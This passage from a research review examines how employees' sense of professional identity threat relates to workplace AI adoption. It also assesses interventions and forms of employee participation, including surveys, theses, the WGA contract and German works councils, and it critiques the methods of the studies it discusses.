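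A larger survey, *Work Design and Multidimensional AI Threat as Predictors of Workplace AI Adoption* (Reich, Wolfe and colleagues, 2026), used answers from 2,257 employees of one organization to compare threats with features of the job as predictors of AI use. The four kinds of threat come from Mirbabaie and colleagues' model. The table shows how each was related to AI use when the other factors were held constant. An odds ratio above 1 means that people who scored higher were more likely to use AI.

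| Factor | Uses AI at all (odds ratio) | How often (standardized estimate) | How long since starting (standardized estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variety of skills in the job | 1.37 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| Autonomy in the job | 1.22 | −0.03 (not significant) | 0.03 (not significant) |
| Threat: more tasks because of AI | 0.98 (not significant) | 0.06 | 0.17 |
| Threat: loss of control | 1.12 | −0.06 (not significant) | 0.00 (not significant) |
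| Threat: loss of skills | 1.04 (not significant) | 0.00 (not significant) | −0.02 (not significant) |
| Threat: loss of status | 0.90 (not significant) | −0.06 (not significant) | −0.09 (not significant) |

No threat was reliably associated with less AI use. Fear of losing status was the only one that consistently pointed in that direction, and the pattern could be due to chance. People who felt they were losing control were slightly more likely to use AI, perhaps because their managers expected them to. Those who thought AI had given them more tasks had been using it for longer, probably because they had had more time to notice.

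Together, the job features and threats explained about 3% of the variation in how often people used AI, compared with the 78% explained in the NHS survey. The difference is mostly due to the questions. Pye and colleagues predicted people's intention to use a technology from their opinions about it, whereas Reich and colleagues predicted behaviour from features of the job and did not include usefulness. Both surveys suggest that an employer who only reduced the threat would gain few new users. The threat still matters, because people can use AI every day and feel diminished, as some of the Danish engineers did.

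### Withdrawing effort and withholding knowledge

Employees who have to use AI may withdraw in other ways, such as cyberloafing (using the internet for private purposes during working hours). Ashraf, Min and Ashraf (2026), in *A Moderated Mediation Model of AI-Driven Identity Threats and Employee Cyberloafing*, surveyed 507 employees who worked with AI, in three rounds between early March and mid-April 2025. In the first round, employees said how far AI had made their skills unnecessary and taken decisions away from them. Three weeks later, they responded to statements about identity threat, such as "Using AI makes me feel discouraged with who I am." In the last round, they reported how often they cyberloafed, for example by sending private emails at work.

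Employees who felt they had lost skills or autonomy reported more identity threat, and those who felt more threat reported more cyberloafing. For lost autonomy, the indirect effect through identity threat is

0.326 × 0.289 ≈ 0.094

The total association between lost autonomy and cyberloafing was 0.340, and identity threat accounts for about 28% of it. Identity threat accounts for almost the same share of the association between lost skills and cyberloafing. Most of each association therefore has some other explanation, such as boredom or resentment at being told what to do.

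Even this is uncertain, because the paper's figures are inconsistent. It lists the two indirect effects as 0.187 and 0.132, about twice what its coefficients imply. The correlation between identity threat and cyberloafing is 0.49 in one table and −0.48 in another. A misplaced minus sign could explain that, but it wouldn't explain why the correlation between losing skills and losing autonomy also changes, from 0.43 to −0.04. Until the researchers resolve these differences, the study is weak evidence that identity threat leads to cyberloafing.

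The three survey rounds are also weaker evidence of cause and effect than they seem. Each feeling or behaviour was measured only once, so nobody knows whether people's cyberloafing had changed. Someone who has been shopping online at work every afternoon for years may be more likely to agree that AI has made their skills unnecessary.

Ashraf and colleagues also measured AI identity, for example by asking whether employees felt close to AI or energized by it. In Mirbabaie and colleagues' survey, employees with a stronger AI identity felt less threatened. In Ashraf and colleagues' study, the indirect link between losing autonomy and cyberloafing through identity threat was almost zero (0.013) among people who identified strongly with AI and 0.243 among those who identified with it weakly. These results suggest the opposite of the warning at the end of the abstract that identifying too much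 with AI may heighten the threat. As in the earlier survey, though, people who identified strongly with AI may have been enthusiastic about it from the start, so encouraging others to identify with it might not protect them.

A threatened employee might also withhold knowledge to stay indispensable. For example, a support technician who thinks the company's AI assistant will learn from every case report might leave out the detail that solved the problem. The evidence for this is thin. *AI-induced job crafting* (Qiao, 2026) cites one scenario-based experiment in which people who perceived AI as a threat were more inclined to withhold knowledge and less inclined to explore new ways of doing things. Qiao could not tell whether the experiment met four of the five criteria for study quality. Reactions to an imagined situation may reveal a motive for hiding expertise, but they don't show how many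 employees actually hide it.

### Helping colleagues use AI

Some threatened employees do roughly the opposite. Ma, Wu and Li (2026), in *Identity Reshaping in Human-AI Collaboration*, surveyed 323 employees of a Chinese mining group that used AI for work such as analysing accident data and drafting safety reports. The employees compared their performance with their colleagues' and reported how much AI threatened them as experts. A month later, they reported how readily they helped colleagues use AI.

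People who rated their own performance highly felt more threatened, and people who felt more threatened were more willing to help colleagues. Ma and colleagues argue that AI reduces the best employees' advantage by helping everyone else catch up, and that they recover their standing by becoming the people who know how to use it. For example, suppose everyone consulted a safety inspector because she could see patterns in old accident records. If AI now finds most of those patterns, she can give her colleagues a reason to come to her again by teaching them to spot the hazards it misses.

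Threat explains at most about 12% of the link between performance and helping, which fell from 0.440 to 0.388 when the researchers took threat into account. Capable employees probably help their colleagues with many things, including AI. The indirect link through threat appeared only among people who thought AI suited their tasks well. This makes sense, because experts have little to fear from a tool that does the job badly, and colleagues have little reason to ask about it.

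Familiarity with AI could also explain part of the pattern. Someone who uses AI all day sees what it can do and is the obvious person to ask for help. Employees who felt more dependent on AI reported both more threat and more helping. The researchers adjusted for dependence, which they measured with a single question, but not for how skilled each person was with the tools.

Employees rated their own performance against others in their department, so the "high performers" were people who thought highly of their own work. The average rating was almost 4 on a five-point scale, although a typical employee should be near the middle. Supervisors' ratings might have produced a different group. The survey also did not follow up with the helpers, so it is unclear whether helping made them feel less threatened. Any relief might be brief if colleagues soon learned to manage without them.

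In Reich and colleagues' survey, by contrast, the most senior employees were the least afraid of losing status. On a five-point scale, this fear averaged 1.84 among directors and 2.31 among analysts. This may be because a director's standing comes partly from a position that AI does not take away, while an excellent analyst's comes from doing the analysis better than other people. If so, the threat would be greatest among skilled employees with little formal authority.

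### Changing one's own job

Job crafting can mean moving towards AI or away from it. Qiao's systematic review covers 15 studies of AI and job crafting published between 2022 and 2025. Employees who saw AI as a challenge they could learn from tended to take on new tasks or redesign how they worked. Those who saw it as a threat tended to protect their existing tasks, avoid AI or withdraw. Awareness of AI or exposure to it had no consistent relation to job crafting once the studies accounted for these judgements.

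This last conclusion partly reflects how Qiao selected studies for the review. Qiao left out those that examined only a direct link between AI and job crafting, without a psychological explanation. The remaining studies were all about how people interpret AI, so they were likely to show that interpretation matters. The studies are also hard to rely on. Of the 12 quantitative ones, Qiao rated the risk of bias as high in one and unclear in the other 11. Most were one-time surveys, which cannot establish cause.

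*Thriving in the Age of AI*, a doctoral dissertation (He, 2025), surveyed 521 full-time employees who used AI tools. Those who felt more identity threat reported more approach crafting as well as more avoidance crafting. The same person might do both. For example, a translator worried about her future might learn to supervise machine translation but refuse to use it on the novels she translates. The result may also arise partly because some respondents agree with most statements, as some of the writers in Varanasi's survey may have done.

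In He's survey, approach crafting was associated with more vitality and more learning, but avoidance crafting was associated only with more vitality. If this holds up, avoiding AI may spare people some strain without preparing them for a changed job. It's hard to predict who will respond in which way. Harmonious passion, the kind that fits comfortably with the rest of a person's life, strengthened the link between threat and avoidance in He's survey. In one of the studies Qiao reviewed, the same passion connected awareness of generative AI with approach crafting, at least at firms that treated their staff responsibly.

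Avoidance seems to alienate employees less when they have more freedom in their work. *Approach or avoidance* surveyed 287 pairs of employees and supervisors in China. Approach crafting was associated with more meaningful work, and avoidance crafting with alienation, the feeling that one's work is no source of pride. Each extra point of avoidance on a seven-point scale was associated with 0.46 points more alienation among employees with little autonomy, but only 0.14 points more among those with a lot. Approach crafting was clearly linked to meaningful work only where autonomy was high.

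Suppose two communications officers dislike using AI. One can choose to write the chief executive's speeches herself and leave the weekly newsletter to the model. The other has to use AI for everything, so she can only put off opening it. Both avoid AI, but only the first has made her job more like the one she wants. This suggests that employers should worry less about avoidance itself and more about employees who have no acceptable way to avoid AI.

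The evidence for this is not conclusive. Employees reported their crafting, autonomy, meaning and alienation at the same time, so any of these could have influenced the others. The researchers did not ask whether employees had to use AI, and compulsory use would change what autonomy means. One measure of employees' satisfaction correlated at 0.71 with their supervisors' ratings of their creativity, which is surprisingly high for answers from two different people and a reason not to rely on the exact figures.

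### A two-week course in job crafting

If threatened employees do better when they reshape their jobs, employers may be able to teach them how. Two master's theses tested ways to help people adapt to AI. *Crafting the AI-Integrated Workplace* (van Ingen, 2025) describes a free online course in job crafting, which participants took on their own over 14 days. Some participants came from a Dutch company, and others were members of the public recruited through LinkedIn and a university course.

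The course had three parts, each with a video, exercises and a goal to carry out at work. In the first, participants listed their tasks and marked where AI might help. In the second, they chose something that would make working with AI easier, such as a colleague's advice, and planned how to get it. In the third, they looked for ways to simplify demanding tasks or deal with difficulties AI had caused. Each goal had to be specific, stating, for example, which colleague to ask, what to find out and by when. A few days after setting each goal, participants noted whether they had worked on it and what they had learned.

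A comparison group watched an introductory video about AI but did not take the course until later. Both groups answered a questionnaire at the start and after two weeks. People who took the course reported using AI more often than the comparison group did (by 1.08 standard deviations), doing more to simplify demanding work (0.87) and finding AI better suited to their tasks (0.81). They did not seek more help or other resources, and the course had no direct effect on how adaptable, proactive or innovative they said they were.

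These effects are large, but they do not show that people felt less threatened, because the questionnaire did not measure identity threat. The course asked people to find uses for AI and set goals for trying them, so it is unsurprising that they reported using it more. People can use AI more often while also becoming more aware of how much of their job it can do.

Only some participants were randomly assigned to the course or the comparison group. The company first provided 39 people for the course but only eight for comparison, so van Ingen moved 15 of the 39 to the comparison group. A computer then randomly assigned 140 people who had signed up online. After many people left the course, the next 48 to sign up were all placed in it. People who signed up late may differ from those who signed up early, and employees of one company may differ from people on LinkedIn.

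Dropout is an even bigger problem. Of the 131 people who answered the first questionnaire, only 61 answered the second. About two thirds of the course group dropped out, compared with one third of the comparison group. At the start, the groups had differed significantly on only one of 26 measures, education. Those who finished were much less alike:

| | Finished the course (28) | Finished in the comparison group (33) |
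|---|---|---|
| Average age | 32 | 39 |
| Highest degree is a master's | 5 (18%) | 23 (70%) |
| Regular users of AI at the start | 14 (50%) | 10 (30%) |

Dropout like this can make a useless course look effective. Suppose the course has no effect, changes in AI use vary in the same way in both groups, and the people who leave are always those whose use has risen least. The third who finish the course would then show a larger average rise in AI use than the two thirds who finish in the comparison group. In this extreme case, dropout alone would create a difference of about half a standard deviation. Real dropout doesn't follow this pattern exactly, but someone who is making no progress with AI seems quite likely to give up a course about it.

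Even if we ignore dropout, the results are imprecise because so few people finished. The estimated effect on simplifying work was 0.87 standard deviations, but the plausible range runs from roughly 0.3 to 1.4, or from a modest benefit to a very large one. The findings of no effect are equally uncertain. With groups of 28 and 33 people, the study had a good chance of detecting only effects of about 0.7 standard deviations or more, so it could have missed a smaller improvement in adaptability.

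Van Ingen also reports that the course made people more proactive and innovative indirectly, by helping them simplify their work and fit AI to their tasks. But the course did not raise proactivity or innovativeness overall. The indirect result shows that people who made more of these changes to their work also tended to become more proactive and innovative, and a burst of enthusiasm for work could account for both.

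### Writing about a personal value

The other thesis, *Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence in the Workplace* (Nunes, 2026), tested a self-affirmation exercise on 200 current or former workers. The exercise was meant to change how people felt about themselves before they heard about AI. According to self-affirmation theory, which dates from the 1980s, people become less defensive about a threat when they have just thought about something they value. Researchers have also used such exercises to help people accept unwelcome health advice.

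Participants were randomly assigned to one of two short writing tasks. Ninety-two people chose a value that mattered to them at work, such as integrity or collaboration, and wrote three to five lines about why it mattered and when it had been relevant. The other 108 wrote about their journey to work. Everyone rated their emotions, then read a fictional email in which their managers announced an AI system that would help with various tasks and might make some of them redundant. They then answered questions about job insecurity, trust in the system and willingness to use it. The session took five to eight minutes.

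The table shows how people who had written about a value differed from the others, in points on a five-point scale. The ranges are rough 95% confidence intervals calculated from the spread of the answers.

| Outcome | Difference | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| Positive emotions | +0.43 | 0.17 to 0.69 |
| Job insecurity | +0.19 | −0.12 to 0.50 |
| Trust in the AI system | +0.08 | −0.16 to 0.32 |
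| Willingness to accept it | −0.11 | −0.36 to 0.14 |

The only clear difference was that people who wrote about a value felt more positive emotions than people who wrote about a commute. They rated their emotions before they read the email, so this difference is not evidence of how people respond to AI. People who trusted the system more were more willing to accept it, but writing about a value did not increase their trust.

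These results are disappointing, but random assignment and a larger sample make them more informative than the course's. The experiment would probably have detected a large increase in people's willingness to accept AI or a large decrease in their insecurity. The ranges are consistent with at most a slight benefit on either question, and they do not rule out that the exercise made people more insecure. It might have done so because Nunes asked people to choose a value that mattered at work, whereas many self-affirmation exercises let them choose one from any part of life. Thinking about what they value in their job may prepare people poorly for learning that a machine will take over some of it.

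The email was also made up for an online questionnaire, so participants had little reason to feel defensive and the exercise had little defensiveness to reduce. The exercise might help employees more at a firm that has announced such a system, or they might find it irrelevant. They would probably also want to know which tasks the system would take over and whether they had any say in it.

Nunes did not measure identity threat either, so it is unknown whether the course or the writing exercise reduces it. A trial would need about 175 people to finish in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a modest reduction of 0.3 standard deviations. At the completion rate of van Ingen's course, more than 500 people would have to enroll in the course group alone. The writing exercise takes only a few minutes, so a large employer could test it much more cheaply on staff who are about to receive a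 real AI system.

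## Giving employees a say in how AI is introduced

Nunes's participants learned about the new AI system from a management announcement. An employer can also ask employees for advice, design the system with them or let them refuse to use it. These options probably protect different parts of employees' professional identity. The table shows how each might work for the loan consultant if the bank introduced a model that drafts credit analyses.

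| Form of involvement | At the bank | What it might protect |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Six months ahead, management explains which analyses the model will draft and who will make the final decision | Competence, because consultants have time to learn new tasks |
| Consultation | Management asks consultants where the model goes wrong, then decides alone | Recognition, because the bank treats them as experts |
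| Joint design | Consultants and developers agree which loans the model will handle and when a person drafts first | Competence and recognition, because consultants can keep the difficult files |
| Right to refuse | A consultant can write an analysis without the model, or elected representatives can block the model | Autonomy, and competence if the consultant keeps practising |

The predictions in the last column come from theories of motivation and identity, and researchers have tested little of it. The forms also depend on one another, since a consultant who does not know how the model works can't judge when to refuse it. Individual and collective rights can conflict too. Representatives may accept a tool that most employees like, even though it means a minority must hand over the work they are proudest of.

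### A survey of Italian office workers

For *Making Artificial Intelligence Work at Work*, Gemmano, Molinaro and colleagues (2026) surveyed 168 Italian white-collar employees between November 2024 and February 2025. All used AI, and it had changed their work. They were a convenience sample, and three quarters had a university degree, so they do not represent Italian office workers in general.

Seven statements measured how far employers had informed, consulted and trained employees while introducing AI. One was "Employees were informed about the main reasons behind the AI implementation." Answers ran from 1 to 6 and averaged 3.8. Other statements measured meaningful work ("The work I do on this job is worthwhile"), job satisfaction and self-rated performance over the previous week.

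People whose employers did more of these things found their work more meaningful, and those who did were more satisfied and rated their own performance higher. The table shows how much higher each outcome was for each extra point on the scale of employer practices.

| Link with employer practices | Satisfaction (1 to 6) | Performance (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Through meaningful work | 0.15 | 0.05 |
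| Direct | 0.17 | 0.09 |
| Total | 0.32 | 0.14 |

Meaningful work accounted for almost half of the link between employer practices and satisfaction, and about a third of the link between those practices and performance. But employer practices and meaningful work were only weakly correlated (0.27), so either one explains only about 7% of the variation in the other.

The path through meaningful work was stronger among people who already liked AI. For satisfaction, it was 0.34 among people whose attitude to AI was one standard deviation above the average, 0.12 at the average, and −0.10 at one standard deviation below, though this last figure is indistinguishable from zero. This could be a problem for employers, because the people who feel most threatened are probably not the ones who like AI. However, the survey can't show how strong opponents of AI respond when their employer consults them,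 because it can have included hardly any. Attitudes averaged 4.6 out of 6, so someone one standard deviation below the average scored about 3.6, still just above the midpoint.

The study also can't show whether consultation helped, because it combines answers to the seven statements into a single score. A firm that sends clear emails and runs good courses but asks for nobody's opinion could get the same score as one that explains little but lets employees choose the tool. Gemmano and colleagues argue that the practices work as a package, since people who know nothing about a system can't contribute much when their employer consults them. That is plausible, but testing it would require a separate score for each practice. The answers to the seven statements were also very closely related (a reliability of 0.94 out of 1). Employers who do one of these things may do them all, or employees may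 have reported a general impression of how well their employer had treated them.

### Influence and satisfaction in the United States

Gallup's *Employees With Influence on Tech Adoption Are More Satisfied* reports answers to a question only about employees' influence, though the question covered any new technology, not just AI. The figures are initial results from the American Job Quality Study, a nationally representative survey of more than 18,000 working adults. Gallup gives no survey dates, but the article cites a study from December 2024, when language models were already common at work.

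Of employees with a lot of influence over which technologies their workplace adopts, 58% were highly satisfied with their job, compared with 24% of those with no influence. Only 12% of employees had a lot of influence and another 25% had some, but 71% thought they and their coworkers should have at least some.

The gap in satisfaction is large, but influence need not be the cause. Satisfied employees may take a generous view of how much their employer listens to them. Managers also have more say over technology, and tend to have better pay and more interesting work. In an invented example, 60% of managers and 25% of other employees are highly satisfied, and influence makes no difference to either group. If managers make up 90% of the people with a lot of influence and 5% of those with none, the two groups' satisfaction rates will be

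0.90 × 60% + 0.10 × 25% ≈ 57%

0.05 × 60% + 0.95 × 25% ≈ 27%

That is close to the gap Gallup found. Real workplaces are probably not divided so sharply, but the example shows why an employer can't use the raw percentages to predict what would happen if it gave employees more influence.

Gallup also compared how much influence people had with how much they thought they should have. More than half (55%) had less than they thought they should, and 28% of this group were highly satisfied, compared with 46% of those who had as much as they thought right. So satisfaction may depend on whether people have the influence they want, as well as on how much they have. A consultant who cares about how the bank judges borrowers may resent not being asked about new software, while one who is happy to leave software to others loses little. But being unhappy at work may also make people want more say over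 everything.

### When employees can take part

An employer that wants to involve people also has to decide when to do it. Kochan, Armstrong and colleagues (2023), in *Bringing Worker Voice Into Generative AI*, a paper prepared at the invitation of MIT's leadership, distinguish four stages. At the bank, they might look like this:

1. Defining the problem. Consultants and managers discuss whether the bank needs faster analyses, fewer bad loans or something else.
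2. Designing the technology and the work together. Consultants try out models, and a standing group that includes them reviews each purchase before the bank makes it.
3. Education and training. Consultants learn to use the model and to catch its mistakes, partly from colleagues.
4. A fair transition. The bank and its employees agree on retraining, other jobs, severance pay or a share of the gains for those whose work changes or disappears.

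Employees have the most influence over their future tasks in the first two stages, because by the third the bank has already decided what the model is for. Kochan and colleagues found that some organizations asked workers for feedback only once the basic design was in operation. Someone at a large AI developer said there was "just no time" to design with workers.

The paper draws on more than 50 interviews, most of them from autumn 2023. They included 22 with AI experts, more than 20 with business leaders, eight with labour leaders and five with researchers who study how AI affects workers. Labour leaders can speak for their members, but the paper does not list ordinary employees among those interviewed, so the interviews are better evidence of how decision-makers involve workers than of how workers experience being involved.

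Kochan and colleagues conclude that AI is more likely to support workers than replace them if more groups help define its purpose. They cite decades of research on earlier technologies, in industries from car manufacturing to health care, in which involving workers improved results. Their conclusion is reasonable given that research, but they did not use their interviews to compare generative AI tools designed with and without workers.

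Joint design can also make experts less needed, because a good design process gets them to explain what they know, much of which is hard to put into words. One call-centre tool that Kochan and colleagues describe used the accumulated knowledge of experienced workers to prompt less experienced ones, who gained most from it. An expert whose advice improves a model may enjoy the recognition at first and then find that colleagues no longer need the advice. Some workers feared that their employers would use such information to take away their jobs. Guaranteeing their jobs would ease that fear, but experts could still lose their special standing.

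### Participation in the AWARE framework

Wharton School's *AI Adoption Is a Leadership Challenge. Here's a Solution* (2026) recommends that managers explain clearly what AI will and will not change, involve employees in finding valuable uses for it, and give everyone access to tools and training. This is the last step of AWARE, which stands for acknowledge concerns, watch how people cope, align support with their needs, redesign work, and empower employees. The article names Colgate-Palmolive and Johnson & Johnson as companies where employees help find uses for AI.

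This advice is good but limited, because finding uses for AI gives employees less power than deciding where it should not be used. The consultant could propose using the model to check borrowers' documents and still have no way to stop its use on difficult loans.

The framework combines psychological theories with earlier research on generative AI and work, according to Harvard Business Review. Surveys support its account of the problem. In one, 85% of leaders but only 51% of workers regularly used generative AI. The support offered for its solution comes from company examples. Wharton School states that participation "fosters ownership and reduces resistance" but gives no figures from those companies and reports no test of the framework. Even if resistance fell, that would not prove that participation protects professional identity, because employees may have given up, as some of the Danish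 engineers had.

### The Hollywood writers' contract

Some employees have rights that their employer can't withdraw. The Writers Guild of America (WGA), the union for American film and television writers, negotiated these rights after a strike in 2023. The table summarises the main rules in the union's agreement with the studios (WGA, 2023).

| Subject | Rule |
|---|---|
| Authorship | AI is not a writer, and text it produces is not "literary material" |
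| Disclosure | A company that gives a writer AI-generated text to work from must say so |
| Credit and pay | Such text does not reduce the writer's credit or minimum pay |
| Compulsory use | A company may not make writers use a program that does the writing |
| Voluntary use | A writer may use generative AI only with the company's consent |

In an example in the agreement, a studio has AI generate a screenplay and hires a writer to rewrite it. The studio must pay the writer at least the minimum for a full screenplay rather than a rewrite, plus the additional amount due when a writer starts without assigned material. The AI's version does not count as source material when the guild determines the credit. If the studio later hires a second writer to revise the script, it owes that person only the minimum for a rewrite, and the first writer's version counts towards the credit.

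Credit gives writers recognition and affects which jobs they can get. The television writer Danny Tolli told Harvard Business Review that no company would let a writer without credits run a show. The contract therefore protects the value of a writer's identity quite well, because it stops studios from giving a machine the credit that colleagues and future employers would see.

The AI article gives less protection to the practice of writing. A studio can't make a writer use ChatGPT to write a script, but it can tell one to base a script on text that ChatGPT has already produced, and the writer has no right under the article to refuse and keep the job. Like the people who edited AI drafts in Zwingmann's experiment, a screenwriter might not feel that the script was their own, even with full pay and credit. The pay rule makes such assignments less likely, though, because a studio that supplies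 an AI draft still has to pay for a whole screenplay.

Writers and studios both have a right to refuse. A writer who wants to use AI needs the studio's permission, and the studio can refuse, for instance because AI-generated material might be hard to copyright. This limits the autonomy of writers who like the technology to protect the studio's property. A studio may also require writers to use AI that does not write, such as a plagiarism checker.

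The successor agreement, WGA (2026), keeps all these rules and adds to only one paragraph. Since 2023, studios have had to meet the guild at least twice a year, if the guild asks, to discuss how they use generative AI. They must now also notify the guild when they license scripts for payment to an unaffiliated company that will train a publicly available commercial AI system on them. The guild can ask to discuss the licence, including any payment to writers, but cannot veto it. The new duty does not cover a studio that trains its own model.

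According to WGA (2026), 90% of the members who voted approved the new agreement, which runs until May 2030. The vote is weak evidence of what they thought about AI, because the agreement also covered pay and a health fund in financial difficulty. Enforcement depends partly on writers. WGA's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a guide for members, asks them to contact the guild if a company asks them to use AI or gives them AI-generated material. A writer worried about being hired again may hesitate to do that.

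### Workplaces with and without works councils

Most employees have no such contract. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) cites a European study in which 20% of service-sector unions reported a collective agreement that dealt with AI and 42% were discussing or negotiating over it. Kochan and colleagues explain that in the United States, unions represent only about 6% of private-sector workers, and employers generally don't have to bargain over a decision to introduce new technology.

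Germany is a better place to compare workplaces, because some have a works council and others do not. A works council is a body of representatives elected by the staff, separate from any union. Employees may elect one in any establishment with at least five employees. *Negotiating AI Works Agreements in Germany* (Brenscheidt, 2026), a guide for employers, stresses that the council has a veto on matters subject to co-determination, so the employer can't just consult it and go ahead.

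ZEW's *Technologisation*, a summary from a German economic research institute, describes a study comparing plants that introduced robots between 2015 and 2018. Works councils protected the existing workers, and productivity rose more in plants that had one. Schlenker, one of the researchers, explains that the councils made sure the robots were suitable and the training adequate. If so, giving employees a say need not hurt productivity. But robots mostly take over physical work, and the study followed workers' employment and wages, not how they saw themselves.

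An earlier study, *Do German Works Councils Counter or Foster the Implementation of Digital Technologies?*, found a less simple pattern in data from 2016. Workplaces with a council had less digital technology overall, but councils seemed to encourage it where many employees did physically demanding work. The study did not measure anyone's reasons, but employees may welcome technology that reduces physical strain and resist technology that takes over their judgement. That would fit the way designers and engineers give AI their dull tasks and keep the ones they care about.

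The evidence on AI itself is mostly descriptive. heise online's *AI Turbo in Operation* reports that, according to a study by Berlin's Weizenbaum Institute, employees' willingness to go along with AI often depends on whether the works council was involved. Haipeter et al. (2024) found that the works council at Deutsche Telekom had an important influence on the company's rules for AI. Both findings suggest that councils can make a difference, but companies that cooperate with their council may also treat employees better in other ways.

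A veto is also of limited use to representatives who do not understand the system. *The Growing Use of AI in the Workplace*, a Weizenbaum Institute discussion paper, examines councils' access to information, their expertise in AI and the agreements they reach. Research on how representation affects professionals' experience of generative AI has hardly begun. *Worker Voice and AI Adoption*, the description of a current Oxford Internet Institute project, calls worker voice in the introduction of new technologies "largely unstudied".

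### Token consultation and falling demand

Employers can consult people without intending to change anything. They might hold a workshop after signing the software contract, or collect 200 suggestions and adopt the three that cost nothing. This could be worse than not asking, because an expert who gets no reply to their advice has new evidence that the firm does not value it. The clinicians at Hospital Alpha had real influence over the display and the framework they helped to build, but administrators still decided whether anyone got time for manual practice.

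One way to check whether employees have a say is to look at which decisions are still open. The bank's consultants have some power if they can change which loans the model handles, when a person drafts first or whether the bank buys the model at all, but not if they can only choose the date of the training course.

Even employees with real power inside a firm can't make customers pay for a skill they no longer need. The bank's consultants might agree excellent rules with management and then lose their clients to a competitor that approves loans in minutes. The writers' contract has a similar limit, because its credit and pay rules only help writers who are hired. In its summary of the new agreement, WGA (2026) says that contraction in the industry has reduced the number of jobs, though it does not blame AI. One labour leader in entertainment also told Kochan and colleagues that the union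 had a deal with the studios but none with OpenAI or Microsoft.

Giving employees a say can still affect how fast a change comes, who loses out and what people do next. For someone whose skill is in less demand, a say in retraining may matter more than a say in how the tool works.

### A trial that randomizes teams

A company about to introduce a generative AI tool could test whether involving employees reduces identity threat. It would randomize whole teams, because colleagues who share work can't easily follow different rules. All teams would receive the same model and the same hours of training. The Italian survey combined training and consultation in one score, so their effects can't be separated there.

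Half of the teams would spend a month deciding with the developers which tasks the AI drafts, when a person writes first, and which tasks stay free of AI. Each of the other teams should receive the rules chosen by a similar team in the first half, with the same explanation. Both groups would then work under identical rules, but only the first would have chosen them. If the second group got management's rules instead, any difference between the groups could be due to the first group having better rules.

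Researchers would adapt George's questionnaire to measure threat before the tool arrives, then three months and a year afterwards. To measure recognition, they would also ask colleagues whom they go to for advice. To test skill, they would have everyone do a short task without AI. They should record attitudes to AI at the start to see whether involvement helps people who dislike AI.

The 175 people per group that a trial of Nunes's writing exercise would need are not enough here, because members of a team influence one another. With teams of ten, and 5% of the variation in threat lying between teams, the number rises by a factor of

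1 + (10 − 1) × 0.05 = 1.45

That makes about 254 people, or 26 teams, in each group. If a fifth of the participants left before the end, the company would need 32 teams in each group, or 640 people in all. The one-day trial at Procter & Gamble had more participants, but keeping the rules in place for a year would be much harder. A third group, in which management consults the teams but makes the decision itself, would show whether consultation works as well as joint design.

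If teams that chose their own rules felt less threatened than teams that were given the same rules, having a say would itself reduce the threat. The comparison would slightly favour the teams that chose, because the rules were written for their work. If both groups felt equally threatened, the content of the rules would matter more than who chose them, and an employer could copy a good set from a similar team instead of asking every team to write its own.
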